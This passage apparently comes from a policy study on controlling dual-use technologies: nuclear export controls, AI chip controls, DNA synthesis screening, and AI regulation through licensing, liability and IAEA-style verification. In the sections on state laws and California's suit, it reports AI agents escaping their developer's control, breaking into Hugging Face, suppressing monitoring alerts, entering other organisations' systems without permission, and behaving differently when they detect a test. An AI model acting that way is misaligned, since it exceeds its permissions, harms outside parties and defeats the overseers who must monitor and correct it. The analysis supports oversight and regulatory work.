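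Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and a company in Dubai handled the shipping. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence knew about the Libyan sales by 2000 and had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to follow parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. They had the ship intercepted in October 2003, and Libya gave up its programme that December.

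Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. In April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every member state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups get weapons of mass destruction. The resolution extended this legal duty to countries like Malaysia, though many of them had few people to enforce the controls.

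Montgomery argues that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler machine to build it. Iran knew the centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. North Korea used plutonium rather than enriched uranium in its first nuclear test in 2006. Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and their knowledge of the machines helped the makers of Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

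This verdict seems too generous. Pakistan got its bomb, and Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. Montgomery's argument also holds only if the buyers could have built a simple centrifuge themselves, but Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a country that buys its programme abroad depends on people who may be under surveillance.

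### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, asked whether countries need foreign suppliers at all. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) traces the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing on formerly secret American and British studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp and his colleagues covered 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

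Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes a claim that fourteen countries had built centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Thirteen of the twenty countries that built centrifuges did so without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Australia started in 1965 with two people and had at most six researchers during the first three years.

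Much of the information needed to build a centrifuge was public. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a working machine in a 1960 report for the American government. Officials left the report unclassified, and the director of Iraq's programme later obtained a copy.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp on how much smaller enrichment plants became. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

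Kemp concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Controls could still slow a country by forcing it to make and troubleshoot its own machines, but could no longer stop it. He wanted governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status.

He wanted to keep the controls because they still restrict better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. A basic centrifuge does about one separative work unit a year, so a country would need about 6,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year. A good commercial machine does 40 or more, so 150 would be enough, and they would be much easier to hide.

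The study is strong evidence about countries that set out to build centrifuges, but weaker evidence for Kemp's claim that nearly all states could build them. Several of the countries that succeeded, including Australia, Italy and Sweden, had advanced industries. Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not run a research programme well enough. Controls add to the difficulties such countries already have.

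Montgomery points to a growing gap between the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons and the number that have built them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that export controls work. Kemp agrees that most capable countries don't build the weapons, and attributes their restraint mainly to good relations with countries such as the United States and a shared belief that nuclear weapons are wrong.

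A better defence of controls is that delay gives a government time to change its mind. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping its weapons project, perhaps because its leaders change or an ally offers protection. If the project takes two years, the chance that the government drops it before finishing is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If controls stretch the project to six years, the chance rises to 47 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, but delay can clearly stop a government from getting a weapon if it is unsure that it wants one. Delay helps much less against a government as determined as Stalin's.

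### Why emerging technologies are hard to list

Officials who restricted centrifuge exports knew what the machines were for, which is harder to know with an early-stage technology. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the president to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and missing from the existing lists. That November, the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, AI, robotics and logistics.

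*Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) reports that most of the replies to the department's notice were negative. People who write control lists normally start with a weapon and work back to the parts it needs, but here they started with whole fields of research and had to guess what weapons might come out of them. Neither the law nor the notice defined "emerging". The AI category included computer vision and language processing, which were already in ordinary phones.

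A broad control can also hinder defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". Security researchers send similar code across borders to report flaws. American companies objected so strongly that the US government withdrew its draft rule and went back to the group to negotiate exemptions, which it won in 2017.

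Proposals to control 3D printers failed among missile suppliers in 2014 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. A control on printers that make turbine blades did pass, mainly because it stopped buyers from using these printers in place of equipment that was already controlled.

In October 2020 the US Commerce Department announced controls on six emerging technologies, so Jones slightly overstated the problem in writing that the United States had not managed to list any by then. The six were narrow items that the Wassenaar countries had already agreed on, such as software for designing the patterns that machines print onto advanced chips. Officials seem able to list a product with a measurable property, but not a whole field of technology.

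Jones also suspects that recent American policy has aimed more at keeping an economic lead than at keeping weapons from dangerous people. The two aims can require different rules. An ally's companies may be commercial rivals but pose little danger, and a government that restricts them for commercial reasons will find it harder to get the ally's help with controls that matter for safety.

### AI chips

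*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those chips need.

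American controls cover finished chips above a set performance, the machines that make them and, since December 2024, the memory. They also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American tools. The rules for China have changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of leading AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits to cover the H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
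| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a weaker replacement |
| July–August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 and arranges to take 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, if the government gets 25 per cent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 applications case by case, and caps sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States |

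The January 2026 rule kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off the market in China. The Trump administration had withdrawn a wider rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. That rule would have required licences to export AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models.

Nvidia and its supporters in the administration argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Montgomery raises a similar question about export controls in general, asking whether the target country learns from a ban which products are worth making at home, while sales would create dependence that the seller could use later. But Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip even after the United States allowed its sale. China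 seems to want its own chips whatever the United States sells, which weakens the case for selling.

Smugglers have exploited weak steps in the procedure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The department announced the case the same day Trump agreed to sales of the H200, one of the chips involved.

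Chinese companies can get around the export controls without smuggling chips. They rent chips in data centres abroad, which American export law did not clearly forbid; in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap. They can also train their models on the answers of better models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

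Both sides of the dispute can cite evidence from China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American systems by only months. But DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. The controls have probably limited how many large models China can train and how many customers it can serve much more than the quality of its best model.

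That advantage may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. As with the centrifuge, some of the scarce knowledge was held by people who could change employers.

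### Open-weight models

Export control depends on sellers dealing with each buyer separately, so that officials can refuse the next sale. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and keep a copy. The withdrawn 2025 rule on model parameters exempted open-weight models because their files were already public.

Open release also has large benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can study how the model works. Open release also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use AI. A US Commerce Department report weighed these benefits against the dangers in July 2024 and recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them yet, because it found too little evidence that they added much to the risk from closed models and information already online. That conclusion was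 fair for the models of 2024, but it needs to be reassessed with each stronger release.

Congress has since become concerned about where the models come from. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. In their report, the chairs call this a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

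These measures could reduce the danger of hidden flaws or of dependence on a rival, but they would not stop a terrorist from downloading the same model. The chairs also want the United States to develop its own open models, which could increase the danger from terrorists if the American models were more capable and their developers did not test them thoroughly before release.

The best time to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered out text on dangerous biology before training some small models. The filtering did little damage to the models' other abilities, and they still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. However, they could use the information if someone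 supplied it in a prompt. The method might also work less well on larger models, which can infer more from the remaining data.

### DNA synthesis

A biologist who wants a particular gene usually emails the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. These companies are the nearest thing biology has to a chokepoint, because a person trying to build a virus from a published sequence has to get the DNA from somewhere. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, its staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

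Most of the large companies belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members promise to screen. Companies that don't screen save money and can offer faster service, so those that do are at a disadvantage unless the law requires everyone to screen.

Screening has failed under realistic conditions. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Each fragment was harmless, but someone with the right skills could have joined them. Companies also can't see what their customers have ordered from other companies.

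AI makes the matching harder. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used AI design tools to create more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, changing each protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape. Some screening programs missed many of these versions. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught on average 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

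In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory for sellers, including those whose customers have no federal funding. Companies that already screen have good reason to support such a law, because it would end the price advantage of competitors that don't.

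Benchtop synthesisers could remove the need to order DNA from a company, because a laboratory that owns one can print its own. Most make strands no longer than a few hundred bases (the letters of the genetic code). An influenza virus has about 13,500 bases, so a user making one would still have to join many pieces correctly. NTI warned in 2023 that machines able to print several thousand bases might be only a few years away. The Australia Group already controls exports of machines that can make more than 1,500 bases in a single run.

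Manufacturers could build machines that screen each sequence before printing it. They could also rescreen customers at each reorder, because many newer machines run only on the manufacturer's own chemicals. Older machines use standard chemicals and are sold second-hand, so this would work only for new designs. A government that wants the safeguard has to require it while few machines are in use.

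### Whether a chokepoint will last

Groves's table of uranium deposits correctly showed how control would weaken once a buyer accepted poorer ore. Officials can ask similar questions about any other input. The answers below are judgements, and those in the last column assume a capable and determined buyer.

| Input | Few suppliers, willing to cooperate? | Is there a substitute? | Must the buyer keep coming back? | How long control lasts |
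|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade uranium ore, 1945 | Yes | Low-grade ore, at a high cost | Yes | About 3 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Partly | A simpler machine made at home | Only until it can make its own | Until the 1970s or 1980s |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, but the sellers want the Chinese market | A larger number of weaker chips | Yes, every few years | Perhaps until the 2030s |
| Synthetic DNA | No, many companies | Sellers that don't screen, or a benchtop machine | Yes, for each order | Depends on the law |
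| Released AI models | No | Not needed | No | Not at all |

For AI there is one more question, which is how quickly the amount of the input needed for the same result falls. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If a rival has only 1/*g* of the computing power that a model takes today, it can train an equally good one after about:

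8 × log₂ *g* months

A rival with a tenth of the necessary computing power would have to wait about 27 months (plausible range 17 to 47) for efficiency improvements to make up the difference. With a hundredth, it would wait about four and a half years. These estimates assume that the rival learns of each improvement and gets no more chips, so smuggling or a new factory would shorten the wait. The leading developers would keep advancing in the meantime, and the rival might never catch up with them. But if the worry is one particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, chip controls give governments only those few years to prepare, and less time if a developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability.

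## Setting duties for developers at home

A government can use whatever time it gains to set rules for developers on its own territory. It can question, fine and, if necessary, close these companies, which it can't do to a foreign laboratory. The rules range from unenforced promises to a ban on starting work without permission.

### The ladder from pledge to licence

| Duty | What it adds | Main weakness |
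|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies can agree to it within weeks | They can also drop it |
| Registration | Officials know who is doing the work | It reveals nothing about how safely |
| Incident reporting | Officials can warn other companies | It comes after the event |
| Mandatory risk assessment | The developer has to look for dangers in advance | The developer marks its own work |
| Outside audit | Someone else checks that work | The auditor may depend on the developer for pay and access |
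| Licence before work begins | The developer has to prove its case first | Delay, and a regulator that may be wrong |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | The developer pays for harm, and pays premiums before any occurs | The largest losses exceed what anyone can pay |

The lighter duties, such as incident reporting, can be more valuable than they look. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted.

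A reporting rule has to cover near misses, and someone has to pass the reports on. American reactor operators now have to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. Ortega, in work that Hatz reviews, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report, so that they don't have to argue about it during a crisis.

Under a licence, a company must convince officials before it can proceed, whereas most of the other duties let it carry on unless officials find a reason to stop it. Wasil and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, recommend a form of this for AI called affirmative safety, in which developers must show that certain risks stay below limits set beforehand. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, so requiring proof of that quality today would amount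 to a ban.

### How the United States regulated nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 initially gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear technology, a stricter control than licensing. There were no private developers to regulate, so no company could cut corners for profit or sell the technology abroad. But the government also supervised itself, mostly in secret. In December 1949, staff at the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a military experiment. That was hundreds of times as much as later escaped from Three Mile Island, and the public learned of it only in 1986.

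When Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, it required them to get a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of issuing both, and also of encouraging the new industry. Giving one agency both jobs was defensible, because nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the Commission or its contractors, and a serious accident would have ruined the industry the Commission was trying to build.

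The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could run there without endangering the public. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway and at first withheld the report. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

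By 1972, scientists from the government's own laboratories were testifying that they doubted the emergency cooling rules the Atomic Energy Commission was defending. Congress split the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate body, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion and weapons.

The split removed the conflict but left the regulator with little reason to approve anything quickly, because the public blames a safety regulator for accidents but gives it no credit for power stations. The NRC authorised no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was only part of the cause, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and utilities cancelled many plants that already had permits. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily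 limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

Some AI regulators have a similar double role. The European Commission set up its AI Office to support European AI and enforce the rules. New York has kept the two roles further apart. In November 2026 the state opened a registration portal for AI developers and launched an AI research centre backed by $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But the regulator is in the Department of Financial Services, and the research centre is at a university.

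### Liability and the Price-Anderson Act

Licensing left open who would pay for an accident. In 1957 private insurers would cover at most $60 million per plant, while a government study estimated worst-case property damage at $7 billion. Manufacturers such as General Electric would not go ahead without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available, and the government covered the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability at $560 million, 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage.

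The Act let the industry start, and it also had advantages for victims. The same fund would pay them whichever company was at fault, so they would not have to work out whether to sue the operator or the maker of a valve. From 1966, companies also had to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident. But victims and taxpayers carried the risk above the cap, and companies had less reason to prevent the worst accidents than smaller accidents.

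In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with an industry pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, now $500 million, every reactor owner has to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor. With some 95 reactors, the pool could raise about $16 billion. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed $60 billion, so the pool would be too small for an accident on that scale.

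The pool gives each owner a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, the companies founded an institute that inspects its members' plants, and the industry's property insurer requires membership. Fear that another accident would close every reactor was probably the stronger motive, but the pool gave the companies a further reason to act. The size of the subsidy that the cap provides is disputed. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 a year per reactor in 2008, a small sum for a power station, but any estimate depends on a guess about very rare accidents.

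Trout, in work that Hatz reviews, treats these liability rules as a precedent for AI. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute proposed requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents, which would make them bear some of the cost of the risks they create.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance would close this gap only if insurers could cover the full harm, and the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital.

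Insurance is therefore better suited to accidents costing millions or a few billion dollars, where insurers can reward careful companies with lower premiums. For the largest dangers, a government has to rely on duties that apply before harm occurs.

### The rules for frontier AI in December 2026

Developers of frontier AI face three main sets of legal duties in Europe and the United States, along with a voluntary accord.

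| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Six companies |
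| Main duties | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also risk assessment, testing and security | Published safety framework and reports on new models | As in California, plus registration | Internal controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board oversight |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Not among the commitments |
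| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

None of the four requires developers to get a licence before training or to carry insurance. The EU comes closest to requiring a licence, because the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its fines for large companies are also much higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for one violation in California.

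The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, including extra questions about the most advanced models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

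The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so it is unclear how far the Act would have applied. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

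The two state laws set a lower threshold for catastrophe than the millions of deaths that nuclear planners worried about. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of several listed ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

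In both states, developers must report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. California also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might have had to report the break-in there. But a rule that depends on injuries will leave out many near misses, which are the events a regulator most needs to hear about.

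New York is still building its enforcement staff. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### The White House accord

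Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
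2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is softer, because the White House said the companies "will aim" to have it meet by that day (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The audits themselves have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

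Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord's terms similarly. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty and can leave the accord, just as Anthropic in February dropped its own commitments to pause.

The accord still has some practical value. The administration got six rival companies to accept outside auditors within months, while Congress has passed no comparable law. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If legislators do so, they can build on working audit teams, provided the companies have given those teams enough access to find problems.

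### Choosing a threshold

A law that imposes duties on developers must specify which developers it covers. Nuclear law can base its threshold on physics. The NRC applies its strictest security rules to anyone holding roughly 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. The amount needed for a bomb changes only slowly as designs improve. AI has no equally stable quantity, so legislators have used computing power and revenue, though many researchers would prefer measured capability.

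One advantage of a threshold based on training compute is that developers know before training starts whether they will cross it. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, so no developer would do it by accident. But the threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. At the pace Epoch AI estimated, after about 27 months a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with a tenth of the operations. For California's law, signed in September 2025, that would be the end of 2027.

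A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer when it is in use. Specialised models can be dangerous with much less compute. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or 2 per cent of the state threshold. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

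A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a frontier model in California or New York without having to publish a safety framework, although it would still have to report incidents. The state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, which stops a large developer from avoiding the threshold by using a small subsidiary.

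Measured capability is closest to what officials care about, but they learn it only after training, when thieves could already steal the model. A developer can choose easy tests or make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities, and models that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Results also go out of date when someone gives the model better tools.

Combining the measures works better than choosing one. Governments can use compute to decide who has to notify them and run tests before and during training. They can then use the test results to decide who faces stricter duties. Low revenue should reduce only a developer's paperwork. The thresholds also have to be kept current. The European Commission can change its compute threshold itself, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

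### California's suit against OpenAI

The main American test of liability after the fact began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

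The first page of the complaint lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, both based on laws that long predate frontier AI. Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers a whole community, such as pollution. The unfair competition claim relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards, which Bonta calls misleading. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force once a company advertises it, and that could apply to the White House accord too. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

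Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks refunds and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company cannot plan its precautions around these penalties, because the total depends so heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, they would come to $2.5 billion.

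OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. It has a point about being singled out. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. A prosecutor chooses whom to sue, but a licence or a testing rule would apply to all of these companies.

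Companies that publish those reports may be supplying evidence against themselves. Bonta, for example, cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional violations. New York has exempted incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but also keeps outsiders from learning about the danger. A regulator could publish the reports after a delay, with sensitive details removed.

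California's case may also take a long time. Local governments in the state sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, partly on a public nuisance theory, and settled in 2019 for $305 million. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a Florida suit that adds claims of negligence and of strict liability, which can make a company owe damages even if it wasn't careless. The Florida suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users, so it has identifiable victims and is closer to an ordinary product case. Neither suit could compensate anyone adequately after a catastrophe, but California's could force OpenAI to change how it tests models before one happens.

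### Capture and lost innovation

Companies can gain influence over the officials who regulate them, a problem called regulatory capture. The Atomic Energy Commission favoured the industry it regulated without needing to be bribed, because its own success depended on reactors getting built. Under the White House accord, the signatories will meet to develop the standards for their own safety work. Each company will also hire its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep a client will have a reason to be lenient.

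How serious this is depends on the duty. An established company has much more to gain from influencing licensing, which gives officials the power to keep competitors out, than from influencing registration or incident reporting. Governments can also choose the auditors themselves and pay them from a levy on the industry. Some of the studies Hatz reviews suggest that private firms audit security and management under public supervision, while a public body runs the most safety-critical tests of models.

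A regulator also needs enough experts to check and challenge what companies tell it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024 for about 95 power reactors and its other work. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, so officials will often lack the time to check a developer's explanation and will have to accept it.

Critics also fear that these duties will slow useful work or drive it abroad. European governments took this concern seriously enough to postpone the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. For frontier models, though, the current duties are mostly testing and paperwork, and they apply to companies that can afford to train such models. Companies can't avoid the European rules by moving abroad, because the rules apply to anyone who sells a model in the EU.

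The objection is stronger against licences, because a decision can take years and an applicant may run out of money while waiting. A government that wants a licence for the most dangerous AI work should therefore fund the regulator before the first application arrives and set a deadline for each decision. It should not let a missed deadline count as approval, since a short-staffed regulator would then license dangerous work by default.

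## Building a monitoring system

A regulator that grants a licence has to check that the company keeps to its terms, and governments that sign a treaty need a similar check on one another. Arms control specialists call this verification, and it relies on evidence rather than trust. The IAEA has more experience than anyone else of verifying compliance for a dual-use technology.

Acton notes that people often compare IAEA safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock, because they deter a government from taking nuclear material by making it likely that others will find out in time to respond. The safeguards cannot physically stop a government from taking the material. In 1946 the American officials who prepared the first plan for international control saw no prospect that a ban relying on inspection alone would provide security. Acton thinks they overlooked deterrence, since they asked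 only whether inspectors could prevent a violation.

### Safeguards step by step

The system works in roughly the following order, part of which NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* also sets out:

1. The government declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant's operator keeps accounts. The operator takes the amount present at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. Any difference is "material unaccounted for".
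3. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras in places such as spent-fuel stores, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between their visits.
4. They visit the plant to examine its records and design, count items and measure some of the material themselves.
5. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find microscopic particles of uranium on a cloth and measure how far someone has enriched them.
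6. Analysts compare all this with the government's declarations, satellite images and other information. The agency draws a conclusion about each country every year.
7. The director general reports problems to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit. The Board decides whether a country has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

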